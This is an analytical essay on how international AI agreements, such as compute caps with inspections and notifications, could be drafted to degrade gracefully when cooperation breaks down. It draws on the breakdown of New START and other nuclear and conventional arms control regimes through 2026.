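# Designing International AI Agreements to Withstand a Breakdown in Cooperation

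## What graceful degradation means for an AI agreement

Arms control agreements usually combine a limit on some weapon or activity with duties to exchange data, admit inspectors, announce certain events and discuss complaints. Researchers have proposed similarly structured agreements for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), under which states would limit the most powerful systems, inspect each other's computing facilities or warn each other of accidents. Anyone drafting such an agreement has to consider the chance that relations between its members will later break down.

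When they do, the parts of the bundle can fail at different times. On 21 February 2023, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons. According to CENJOWS (2026), an Indian military think tank, Russia kept observing the warhead ceilings, but inspections and treaty notifications ended. The ceilings remained in place without inspections for almost three years, until the treaty expired in February 2026.

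The INF Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet ground-launched missiles. According to *The Irreversibility Paradox* (2023), a comparison of six arms control agreements, many of the treaty's monitoring provisions expired on schedule ten years after the two sides had finished destroying the missiles, while the ban itself stayed in force. Politics mostly decides which parts of an agreement survive a dispute, and drafters can't control that, but the INF negotiators did choose which part would end first.

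### The idea and its three tests

In engineering, graceful degradation is a system's ability to keep working in a limited way after much of it has failed. Its purpose is to prevent catastrophic failure, according to TechTarget's *graceful degradation*.

SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws*, an aviation safety reference, describes a good example of graceful degradation in Airbus airliners. Normally the flight computers relay the pilot's stick commands to the control surfaces and block any that would stall the aircraft, overspeed it or roll it too far. After certain faults the system drops to "alternate law", which lacks automatic stall protection but still guards against overstressing the airframe. Worse faults bring "direct law", in which the surfaces simply follow the stick, with no protections or autopilot. If all the computers temporarily lose power, a mechanical link to the tail and rudder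 lets the pilots hold level flight while they restart the computers. The engineers settled this order before the aircraft flew, preserving steering the longest and designing the last mode to make recovery possible.

Computer scientists have a more formal version. In *Specifying graceful degradation*, Herlihy and Wing (1991) proposed writing a family of specifications for a program, each tied to a set of conditions. While all the conditions hold, the program meets its preferred specification. When some fail, it may also behave in ways that are "undesired but tolerated", which the designer has specified in advance. The idea carries over to treaties fairly directly. An agreement supported by a data exchange and inspections has four possible states: both measures running, only the data exchange, only the inspections, or neither. Most drafters write rules only for the first state, so the parties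 have to improvise in the other three.

An agreement between states degrades gracefully if it loses its functions one by one under strain and keeps the most important ones longest. The strain here is a *rupture*, a political break after which at least one party stops some or all of the cooperation it had agreed to. Three tests show how well an agreement would degrade.

Once a party stops cooperating, the only functions of an agreement that still work are those that need nothing from that party. Satellites can still observe its territory, for example, but even well-designed inspections cannot go ahead if it has cancelled the inspectors' visas.

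After cooperation breaks down, the information each side has about the other gradually goes out of date. A list of where a country keeps its AI chips, for example, is accurate on the day of the last inspection and a little less accurate each week after. Warning time can shrink much faster. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) responds to the criticism that AI agreements would be unstable because each side could gain by suddenly defecting. It argues in part that near-real-time monitoring would leave a defector perhaps only hours to complete a decisive move. If the monitoring stops, that reassurance is lost immediately.

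How easily states can restart what has stopped depends in large part on *continuity of knowledge*, an unbroken record of what exists and where, which is hard to rebuild once monitoring has lapsed. Political disputes unrelated to the agreement's subject can also block a restart. *The Irreversibility Paradox* argues that, after the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, Iranian military help to Russia in Ukraine made new talks politically untenable.

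A measure that fails as soon as cooperation breaks down can still be easy to restore. A hotline may stop working at once because it depends on the other side answering, but reviving it takes little more than a decision to answer. A permanent inspectorate, by contrast, is slow to rebuild after its staff have dispersed.

One objection is that softening the consequences of a breakdown gives states less reason to avoid one. A state that can expel inspectors and still benefit from the other side's restraint has less reason to let them stay. The best available reply is that *The Irreversibility Paradox* found agreements with more flexibility, typically a withdrawal clause or an end date, to be more durable. This evidence is weak because almost every arms control treaty has a withdrawal clause, so six cases reveal little about the clause's effect, and the paper rates only one of the six as still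 in force and working relatively well. An agreement should therefore be drafted so that a party that stops cooperating loses something it values.

### What an AI agreement would limit, and with what parts

Proposals for AI limits have four main objects.

- Training compute is the amount of processing used to train a model, which developers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary arithmetic steps of a computer.
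- Data centres and chips are the physical plant, and a rule on them would govern how many specialised chips a state holds, where, and what they run.
- Model capabilities are what a trained system can do; Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives the example of a rule that training must stop once a model's skill at cyberattack reaches a set score.
- Dangerous uses are particular applications, such as letting AI launch military strikes. In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions, though neither side explained how that would work, as Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported.

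Drafters have focused most on compute because computing operations are easier to define and count than capabilities. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would rather limit capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Their paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, contains the full text of a treaty that the United States and China would lead, with AI versions of nearly every part of an arms control treaty.

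Those parts are fairly standard. Deep Cuts' *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that binding treaties set out obligations, ways of verifying them and an agreed understanding of what counts as non-compliance, and that they often create a special body for implementation. *Verification* here means gathering information on a party's conduct to judge whether it keeps its commitments. Its main *cooperative measures*, sources of information that the monitored state must supply or allow, are declarations and inspections.

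| Part | What it does | Its form in the draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Fix what the parties may not do | No training run above 10²⁴ FLOP; no cluster stronger than 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility |
| Declarations | Tell the others what a party has | Mandatory reports that help to locate existing AI chips |
| Inspections | Let outsiders check on the spot | American and Chinese inspectors at the training site, who must both approve any run above 10²² FLOP in writing |
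| Notifications | Announce a specified event | A report before each run above 10²² FLOP, with the code, the data and an estimate of the compute |
| Consultative body | Settles complaints and updates the rules | An Executive Council of the United States and China, with a technical body under it |
| Enforcement | Attaches consequences to a breach | Sanctions and, if those fail, action to disrupt the forbidden project |

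The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fit in two servers. The authors call their numbers best guesses. A notification in another agreement might instead be a warning that a serious AI incident has occurred.

Applying the three tests to a few of these provisions shows how much they depend on each other. Suppose China recalls its inspectors. The draft requires written approval from both countries for every run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, so all such runs become unlawful at once in every member state, just when checking them becomes hardest. The Executive Council acts only by consensus, so it cannot adapt the rule unless China takes part. The head of the technical body can change a threshold alone in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

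The cap, meanwhile, becomes less effective if it isn't lowered. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. If that trend continued, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve one year after the rupture what had taken 3 × 10²⁴ before it, and after two years what had taken 9 × 10²⁴. To keep the same limit on capability, the Council would have had to lower the cap to about 1.1 × 10²³ by then. The draft restricts research into better training methods to slow this trend, but checking on researchers relies partly on interviews, which also depend on cooperation.

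Most work on AI verification is about how to build cooperation in the first place. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) assume global political will like that of the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They allow that a country might still cheat, but designing for a world in which that will existed and then faded is a different problem.

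### Five kinds of rupture

A *lapse without renewal* happens when a fixed-term agreement expires and the parties don't renew or replace it. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that because everyone knows the date in advance, AI developers who expect no renewal can spend the final months preparing to scale up.

*Suspension* means that a party stops performing some or all of its obligations while the agreement formally remains in force, as Russia did with New START in 2023. *Withdrawal* means leaving for good, usually after a notice period. The standard clause lets a state withdraw if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, and the United States invoked it in December 2001 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Finke looked at nuclear, biological and environmental agreements and found none with criteria for ending the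 whole treaty. Their exit rules were mainly for a state that wants to leave early.

In *a dispute over an alleged violation*, one party accuses another of cheating, and the accused party denies it or makes a counter-accusation. In *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control*, Podvig (2019) examines three such disputes, one each under the ABM, START and INF treaties. In the INF dispute, the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty with a cruise missile, and Russia accused the United States of violating it by deploying certain launchers. The dispute ended when the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

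*Spillover from an unrelated crisis* is damage to AI cooperation caused by a dispute over something else. For example, McNamara (2024) warned in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* that Chinese support for Russia's war in Ukraine could obstruct dialogue on AI safety between China and the West.

These categories overlap. Lapse, suspension and withdrawal are legal events, and an alleged violation or a spillover may cause one of them. After the United States changed its disposal method under a US-Russian agreement on surplus weapons plutonium, Russia called the new method non-compliant and on that ground suspended its participation in 2016 and withdrew in 2025, according to CISS's *Why a 25-year-old plutonium accord still matters*. The causes still deserve separate treatment because cooperation can stall before anyone takes a legal step. Inspections under New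 START had run into trouble over the pandemic, visas and flight crews before Putin announced Russia's suspension of the treaty.

### Learning from nuclear arms

No binding international agreement limits frontier AI. The Council of Europe's AI treaty is binding, but *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty* explains that it does not cover national defence or most research on systems before their release. Washington and Beijing agreed on an incident channel in September 2026, but it was still a plan that November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Evidence on how AI agreements break down therefore has to come from proposals and other fields, above all nuclear arms control.

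The comparison with nuclear arms control can mislead because software is harder to detect than a missile. Baker observes that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and give off radiation. A trained model is a file that someone can copy, and private companies build most models, for uses all over society. The comparison works better for frontier training, which needs thousands of expensive chips in one place or closely linked, and Baker limits his comparison to that kind of training. But even when satellite images reveal a data centre, they don't show what the machines inside are computing. The nuclear record will therefore tend to make an AI agreement look stronger than it is on the first test, which is how much still works the day after cooperation breaks down.

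AI also changes faster than nuclear weapons. A ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads meant much the same in its tenth year as in its first, but a compute cap becomes outdated sooner. The threefold yearly trend is only an average, and a single invention can exceed it. Scher and colleagues quote an estimate that the transformer architecture behind today's language models cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years' progress. AI diplomacy may also have less time than nuclear diplomacy, which took roughly 25 years after the first bombs to produce the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If a nuclear limit stayed useful for three years without inspections, a drafter should assume that an unattended AI limit would become outdated sooner.

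The main reason to still compare AI agreements with nuclear ones is that almost all the historical evidence comes from nuclear arms control. Baker counts over fifty years of international monitoring and more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements. Outside the nuclear field, there have been only two major arms control agreements with such requirements since the Second World War, on chemical weapons and on conventional forces in Europe. Several of the nuclear agreements have since broken down, some within the last decade, even though the governments involved had the technical means to continue. What those governments gave up first and what they kept depended more on how rivals treat each other than on nuclear physics.

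## How New START came apart, and what outlived it

New START broke down in stages over almost six years, and the two governments announced nearly every step. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed the treaty in 2010. It entered into force on 5 February 2011 for ten years, with an option to extend it for five more. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin used that option in 2021, days before the treaty would have expired.

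### The treaty in working order

The treaty's *central limits*, its main numerical ceilings, were the same for both countries. Each could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and could own up to 800 launchers and bombers, including those not in service. According to *The Aftermath*, an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the 800 ceiling served to prevent *breakout*, a fast move beyond agreed limits before others can respond.

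Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. Every March and September they exchanged databases of their forces and bases, and in between they notified each other when a missile or launcher moved or changed status. Every long-range missile and heavy bomber had a unique identifier, so inspectors could match what they saw to the database. The two sides also exchanged telemetry, the technical data that a missile transmits during a test flight, from an agreed number of launches each year. A Bilateral Consultative Commission had to meet at least twice a year to deal with problems. Each side promised not to obstruct the other's *national technical means*, which are satellites and other remote monitoring that a state can use without the other's permission.

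By 1 February 2023 the two countries had logged 328 inspections, 25,449 notifications, 42 data exchanges and 19 commission meetings, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), an account in an American law journal. The notifications averaged almost six a day. No inspections took place after March 2020, but until then they averaged about 36 a year, the full quota for the two sides together.

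### How a temporary pause became permanent

In March 2020 Washington and Moscow agreed to pause inspections because of the COVID-19 pandemic, but data exchanges and notifications continued. From mid-2021 the two sides discussed restarting inspections but couldn't agree. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and that June the United States declined to renew the pause. On 8 August it gave notice of an inspection, and within a day Russia declared all its facilities temporarily exempt from inspection.

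Russia invoked a clause in the treaty's protocol that lets a state temporarily exempt facilities from inspection. It argued that American visa and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States, so restarting inspections would favour the American side. The United States replied that the clause covers specific conditions at specific facilities, and that Russia had named none. It also said that Russian inspectors had visas and usable air routes and could take commercial flights. According to *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* (Bugos, 2023), Russia also called the inspection requests cynical after the suspension, because Ukraine had tried to strike the same bases and, Russia alleged, had American help.

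The consultative commission existed for disputes like this one. It had scheduled a session in Cairo starting on 29 November 2022, its first in a year, with inspections on the agenda. Russia called the session off shortly beforehand and refused to reschedule, although the treaty required a session within 45 days of the date originally requested. Deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov first described the meeting as postponed and later said it had "just been canceled".

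The pause in inspections would end unless both sides kept renewing it. Once the United States stopped, Russia again had a duty to admit inspectors. Washington could then call Russia's refusal a breach, as it did in January 2023, but this didn't bring inspectors back.

The parties had agreed to pause inspections because of a health emergency. Restarting them was difficult largely because the attempt came in the first year of a war, when visas, flights and the safety of Russian bases were also in dispute. A drafter who allows pauses in AI inspections, for example after a security scare at a data centre, should assume that relations may be worse when the pause ends. It would help to settle the visas, flights and staffing for a restart in advance, and to require more frequent declarations while the inspectors are away. An exemption clause should require a state to name the facility, the reason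 and the number of days, because Russia used a clause without such limits to close its whole territory to inspectors.

### Suspension and countermeasures

Putin announced the suspension on 21 February 2023, and it took effect a week later. New START has no provision for suspension, and the United States called the move legally invalid. Russia's terms for returning were that the United States end its support for Ukraine and that future arms control talks take account of the British and French arsenals.

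The United States responded with *countermeasures*, which are proportionate and reversible breaches that international law permits in response to another state's breach. The US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) lists four. On 30 March 2023, after confirming that Russia would not send its database, the United States withheld its own. On 1 June it stopped sending treaty notifications, revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and aircrew along with the clearances for their aircraft, and said it would not provide telemetry.

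| Measure | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Paused March 2020; refused from August 2022 | Paused March 2020; ready to resume June 2022; access revoked 1 June 2023 |
| Consultative commission | Called off the November 2022 session | Kept asking for a new date |
| Twice-yearly data | Last declaration dated September 2022 | Withheld from 30 March 2023 |
| Treaty notifications | Stopped 28 February 2023 | Stopped 1 June 2023 |
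| Telemetry | Stopped with the suspension | Refused in the June 2023 countermeasures |
| Central limits | Pledged until expiry, then conditionally | Observed in 2023; "no longer bound" since February 2026 |
| Launch warnings under a separate agreement | Still sending in August 2026, by its own account | Still sending in June 2023 |

Some of these losses followed from earlier ones. The commission had to agree each year on how many launches the telemetry exchange would cover, so when Russia refused to meet, there was no agreed number and no duty to exchange anything. Most notifications existed to support verification, especially together with inspections, so they were less useful once inspections stopped. A drafter can avoid the telemetry problem by including a default number that applies in any year when the joint body fails to set another. The AI treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues is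 vulnerable to the same problem through its Executive Council.

The United States said its countermeasures were meant to bring Russia back into compliance and to deny it the benefits of a treaty it refused to obey, but they achieved only the second aim. For three months Russia had been receiving American notifications without sending any of its own, and losing them did not change its course. This is unsurprising, because Moscow cared much less about missile data than about changing American policy on Ukraine. As a result of the American response, by June 2023 neither country was carrying out the treaty's cooperative measures.

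### What stayed in place

On the day of the suspension, Russia's foreign ministry promised to respect the central limits while the treaty remained in force and to continue exchanging notices of long-range missile launches. The United States said in June 2023 that it was also keeping to the limits.

Both New START and a separate 1988 agreement required launch notices, so the duty to send them remained when Russia suspended New START. The United States likewise continued to send notices of launches under the 1988 agreement and of major strategic exercises under a 1989 agreement. Launch notices also protect the country that sends them, since an unannounced test could look like the start of an attack.

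The United States also kept releasing some information unilaterally. In May 2023, while withholding its full database from Russia, it published its totals under the treaty's three limits. The table compares them with Russia's last declaration.

| | Limit | United States, 1 March 2023 | Russia, 1 September 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 662 | 540 |
| Warheads counted on them | 1,550 | 1,419 | 1,549 |
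| Launchers and bombers, in service or not | 800 | 800 | 759 |

The US government described the published totals as a small part of the data it had withheld. They don't include figures for individual bases, and Russia could no longer send inspectors to check them. They are still useful because they put a government publicly on record with a figure that foreign intelligence services can compare with their own estimates. Governments could also publish their total chip counts if an AI agreement broke down, though rivals would have less to compare the figures with, because chips are easier to hide than submarines.

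### Judging compliance without inspectors

By the time the United States reported on Russia's compliance for 2022, there had been no inspections for nearly three years. As a result, the State Department could not determine whether Russia had stayed under the warhead limit throughout the year, although it thought Russia was probably under it at the end, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that promotes arms control. Russia's declared total was so close to the limit that two more warheads would have broken it.

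After the suspension, reports concluded that Russia had not gone far above the limits. The report on 2024 raised more suspicion of a small excess. FAS quotes its finding that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of that year and "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during parts of it.

FAS points out that this judgement rested on national technical means. Remote sensing is good at counting large objects, and FAS thinks satellites could verify the number of missile launchers and track heavy bombers. Warheads are harder to count because they sit inside the missile, where only an inspector can count them directly. The doubts in the American reports were therefore about warheads. Without inspections, the United States could still rule out a large violation but had lost much of its ability to rule out a small one.

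The United States could tolerate that loss because it needed only to detect violations involving hundreds of warheads. In January 2023 the State Department had found that Russia's non-compliance created no strategic imbalance, and a few warheads above the limit of 1,550 would hardly have changed that. A limit on AI training leaves less room for error, because a single forbidden run could produce the system that the agreement exists to prevent. An AI agreement that had to fall back on satellites would therefore need a way to detect even one violation.

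### Expiry without a replacement

On 22 September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries informally observe the central limits for one year after the treaty expired. The offer did not include verification. Donald Trump told a reporter that the proposal sounded like a good idea, but on 4 February 2026, the day before the treaty expired, Russia's foreign ministry said that Washington had never formally replied.

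Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, describes reports that U.S. and Russian negotiators in Abu Dhabi discussed a six-month informal understanding and a return to arms control talks just before the treaty expired. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not. On the day the treaty expired, Trump wrote that he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead.

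On 11 February foreign minister Sergei Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia was still respecting the limits, but would do so "only as long as the United States does not exceed the above limits". Six days later Christopher Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, denied that there was any gentlemen's agreement to observe the old limits. RFE/RL's *New START* reported him as saying that the United States was "no longer bound" by them.

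Lavrov's condition is hard to apply without verification. Moscow has to use its own intelligence to judge whether American forces remain under the limits, with no data exchange to correct a mistake. The American report on 2024 shows how uncertain such an estimate can be, and even a mistaken Russian finding that the United States "may have exceeded" the limit by a few warheads could end the pledge. An informal promise to match the other side's restraint therefore works better if both sides keep publishing their totals, as Washington did in 2023.

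The lapse also reopened questions that New START had settled. American officials now wanted a treaty to include China and to cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, while Russia wanted Britain and France to take part. China refused to join, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. In early February Ryabkov said that even a dialogue would require "far-reaching shifts" in American policy towards Russia. Replacing a treaty lets every government bring back the demands it had dropped, which a single decision to renew it for a few years would avoid.

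Meanwhile, US capacity to run a treaty was shrinking. FAS reports funding cuts at the State Department, the Energy Department's nuclear non-proliferation office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and expects them to make a successor treaty harder to carry out even if politics allowed one. A drafter who wants to be able to restart inspections should therefore fund the staff separately from the inspections.

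### From expiry to the Shenzhen summit

Through most of 2026 Russian officials alternated between asking for talks and ruling them out. In July Ryabkov said that the United States had chosen an arms race after refusing to observe the central limits voluntarily, according to Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026). In September Peskov said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday". On 20 October RIA Novosti reported that Peskov had called for the two countries to resume talks on strategic stability. Later that day, the agency's *Рябков* (2026) reported that Ryabkov saw no grounds for resuming arms control dialogue.

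Launch notices seem to have outlived New START. On 12 August 2026 the United States and 40 other countries urged every state to give at least 24 hours' notice of ballistic missile and space launches. Life.ru's *МИД России назвал несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026) reports that Russia's foreign ministry dismissed the appeal as legally unfounded, but added that it was not aimed at Russia, which already exchanges such notices with Washington and others. This is only Russia's account, and Moscow had a reason to look responsible. But the claim is more believable because the ministry was acknowledging routine cooperation with Washington while arguing with it about launch notices. If it is right, the notices had outlasted the last inspections by more than six years and the treaty by six months.

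The leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their joint declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeats that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The leaders also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The declaration contains no numerical limits or verification measures and does not mention New START. Officials had played down hopes of a major deal before the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). The promised dialogue is still progress since October, when Ryabkov saw no basis for one, and it includes China. But as of early December 2026, New START has no successor, and nobody has restored its data exchange or inspections.

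### Why the ceilings may have held

The ceilings stood for almost six years without inspections, and for nearly three of those years without data exchanges. In September 2026, more than seven months after the treaty expired, there was still no sign that either country had deployed extra warheads or launchers (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). This may mean that a limit can survive without its checks, or that neither government much wanted to exceed these particular limits.

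There is good evidence for the second explanation. Both countries had planned their nuclear modernisation assuming that neither would exceed New START's levels. In March 2023 the United States was 131 warheads under the limit. Adding warheads is also slow. FAS estimates that the United States could realistically put another 400 to 500 on its submarines, but this would take many months because each boat has to return to port. Refilling 50 empty silos would probably take several years. Filling every missile to capacity would also give commanders fewer options, since a submarine could then fire only fully loaded missiles.

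The ceilings did constrain some decisions, however. Russia declared 1,549 warheads against a limit of 1,550, and FAS believes Russia had removed warheads from several types of missile to comply. The United States was exactly at the limit of 800 launchers and bombers, and had disabled four launch tubes on each of its missile submarines to comply with the treaty. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million to begin reopening the tubes after 1 March 2026.

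It is too early to tell whether the treaty's legal force alone limited deployments. If it did, deployments should eventually rise now that the treaty has expired. But loading submarines takes many months, so a decision made in February 2026 might have had little effect by September. Bombers are faster, and the United States could load them with weapons from storage within days or weeks. Lavrov's conditional pledge may also be restraining both sides for now. And with no data exchange, outside observers would probably miss a modest increase, so the absence of visible growth rules out only a large and rapid one.

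An AI limit would probably face stronger pressure than New START's ceilings did. Those ceilings were close to the forces that both militaries planned to have, whereas a cap on training compute matters only if it stops runs that developers would otherwise carry out. A government that left such a cap could also exceed it faster than a government could add warheads to submarines, because the chips would already be installed and running permitted work. New START's record is therefore weak evidence that a compute cap would last for years without verification. It is better evidence for AI warnings modeled on missile launch notifications. Both sides had their own reasons to continue those notifications, which rested on an agreement that didn't need to be renewed when New START expired.

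## What other arms control regimes lost and kept when they broke down

Inspections under New START stopped years before its limits on nuclear weapons ended. Other regimes broke down in a different order. Iran, for example, exceeded the limits in its nuclear deal while inspectors were still in the country. Eight cases since 1979 give some idea of which parts of an agreement tend to last, though they are weaker evidence of why.

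### Nuclear limits between Washington and Moscow

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. The treaty capped long-range missile launchers and bombers, and each side was to check the other using satellites and other national technical means, without inspectors. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks II (SALT II)*, Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. It never entered into force, but Ronald Reagan pledged in 1982 not to undercut it as long as Moscow showed equal restraint. Both sides largely observed the limits until 1986, according to Just Security's *The End of Treaty Nostalgia*.

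Verification became harder before the United States exceeded a SALT II limit. In a statement on 27 May 1986 (Reagan Library, 1986), Reagan complained that the Soviet Union was encrypting telemetry from its missile tests in a way that impeded verification. He also accused it of deploying a forbidden new missile, the SS-25, and announced that the United States would stop basing its forces on SALT standards. The United States exceeded the limit on 28 November, when it finished converting its 131st B-52 bomber to carry cruise missiles without retiring anything in exchange. In *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Reagan's national security adviser, Poindexter, suggested that the Defense Department announce this so that it would not look like a new decision.

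Reagan blamed Soviet violations, but the SALT II limits were also becoming harder for the United States to keep. In 1979 it had 550 land-based launchers for multiple-warhead missiles and the Soviet Union had about 600, while the treaty allowed each country 820. By 1985 new Trident submarines were bringing the United States up to a broader limit of 1,200 launchers. To make room for the seventh Trident, the United States had to dismantle an older Poseidon submarine or 14 Minuteman missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Treaties*. Reagan gave up a Poseidon that year. In 1986 he retired two more, but said he would have kept them if refuelling had been worth the money. By November his advisers unanimously wanted to overhaul the next two.

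SALT II allowed a build-up even while it held. By Reagan's figures, Soviet missile warheads rose from about 7,000 to over 9,000 after 1979, because the treaty limited the number of launchers rather than the total number of warheads they carried. A cap on the number of AI chips would similarly let total computing power grow if chips kept getting faster.

The two governments' consultative commission continued after the American decision and held a special session in July 1986 at Soviet request, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260*. At that session, the United States said it would not deploy more strategic delivery vehicles or ballistic missile warheads than the Soviet Union unless the threat changed significantly. This was a looser limit, and Washington could apply it only by estimating Soviet forces.

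START I, the first treaty to cut long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 December 2009, before its successor was ready. Inspections and data exchanges stopped. American monitors also left the missile factory at Votkinsk, where they had watched the gates since 1988, and they never returned. The day before the treaty expired, Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev had promised to keep working together in its spirit. A 2002 treaty with lower ceilings stayed in force, but it had no verification rules of its own. The gap between START I and New START lasted 14 months, and inspections restarted in April 2011. The recovery was easy mainly because both governments wanted it and had been negotiating the new treaty throughout. Neither had much reason to expand its arsenal, since both were far below START I's ceiling of 6,000 warheads.

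The United States left the ABM Treaty, which had restricted missile defences since 1972, on 13 June 2002. The next day, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty banning land-based missiles with multiple warheads. START II had never entered into force, and the Russian parliament had made it conditional on the ABM Treaty's survival. START I and its inspections continued for another seven years. The Soviet Union had warned in 1991 that an American exit from the ABM Treaty might justify leaving START I too, but Russia did not act on the warning, probably because it could not afford a larger force and valued the inspections.

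The INF Treaty's inspections had ended on schedule in 2001, so when the United States withdrew in August 2019, little was lost except the ban itself. Russia then declared a moratorium, promising not to deploy ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres in any region until American ones appeared there. NATO dismissed the offer because it believed that Russia had already deployed such a missile, the 9M729. If NATO was right, the moratorium restrained Russia very little. In 2020 Vladimir Putin proposed mutual checks at the disputed sites, but the two sides never arranged any. The moratorium formally lasted six years, although Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at Ukraine in November 2024. Russia ended it in August 2025, citing American deployments in Europe and Asia.

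### Agreements with many members

The Open Skies Treaty lets its members fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over one another's territory and share the pictures. The United States left in November 2020, complaining that Russia restricted flights over some areas. Russia asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not pass images to the United States, and left in December 2021 after failing to get that assurance. The other 32 members kept the treaty in force. Most of them are allies or partners, and they lost the flights they had valued most, which were over Russia. They kept their procedures and trained crews, which would make it easier for Russia to return.

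The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990, capped tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals. Russia suspended it in December 2007 and immediately stopped sending data and admitting inspectors. NATO members kept sending Russia their data until November 2011. They continued to exchange data and inspect one another until 2023, when Russia withdrew and they suspended the treaty.

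Russia kept taking part in the Vienna Document for about 15 years after it suspended the CFE Treaty. The document is a separate set of political commitments among the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, and it provides for yearly data on forces, a few inspections and advance notice of large exercises. Russia most likely stayed because the document set no ceilings and let Russian officers inspect NATO forces. But in February 2022 Russia refused to use the document's procedure to explain its troops around Ukraine, and by 2023 it had stopped submitting its yearly data. The document therefore did not give the reassurance it was designed for.

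The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 is not in force because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. A preparatory commission in Vienna nevertheless operates a network of about 300 monitoring stations, which detect explosions from vibrations in the ground, oceans and air, and sample the air for radioactive traces. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. Russia revoked its ratification in November 2023 but remained a signatory and said its stations would continue to send data. Members have an incentive to keep the system running because they all receive the data and can also use it for tsunami warnings.

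The CTBT network is the best example of monitoring that works without a treaty in force, but it is incomplete. Members cannot demand on-site inspections until the treaty takes effect, and the stations might miss a very small explosion. Because of these gaps, the stations could not settle a dispute over Russia's compliance with a testing moratorium. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023) notes that State Department reports had raised concerns about that compliance.

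### Iran and the loss of continuity of knowledge

In 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its enrichment of uranium, a process that produces reactor fuel and, if taken further, material for bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, gained extra cameras and wider access. These added to the inspections Iran already had to accept under its safeguards agreement, which has been in force since 1974 under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

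Donald Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. A year later Iran began to abandon its limits in stages. It was enriching uranium to 5% by July 2019 and to 20% in January 2021. Full monitoring continued until February 2021, when Iran stopped carrying out the deal altogether. By that April it was enriching to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Monitoring still had value after Iran exceeded the limits, because other governments knew how far it had gone.

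Inspectors maintain continuity of knowledge by verifying a starting stock, recording what comes in and goes out, and using cameras and seals so that nothing moves unseen between their visits. The 2015 deal extended these records to the workshops that make centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Cameras in the workshops let the IAEA account for the centrifuges made there as well as those installed at the enrichment plants.

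For about 15 months after February 2021, Iran and the IAEA kept the cameras running and storing recordings that inspectors could not view. If the parties had revived the deal, the IAEA could have used the recordings to fill the gaps in its record. In June 2022, at Iran's request, the IAEA removed 27 cameras and two automatic monitors, one for enrichment and one for heavy water. Its head, Rafael Grossi, called the remaining chance of reconstructing the record "very, very small", according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*.

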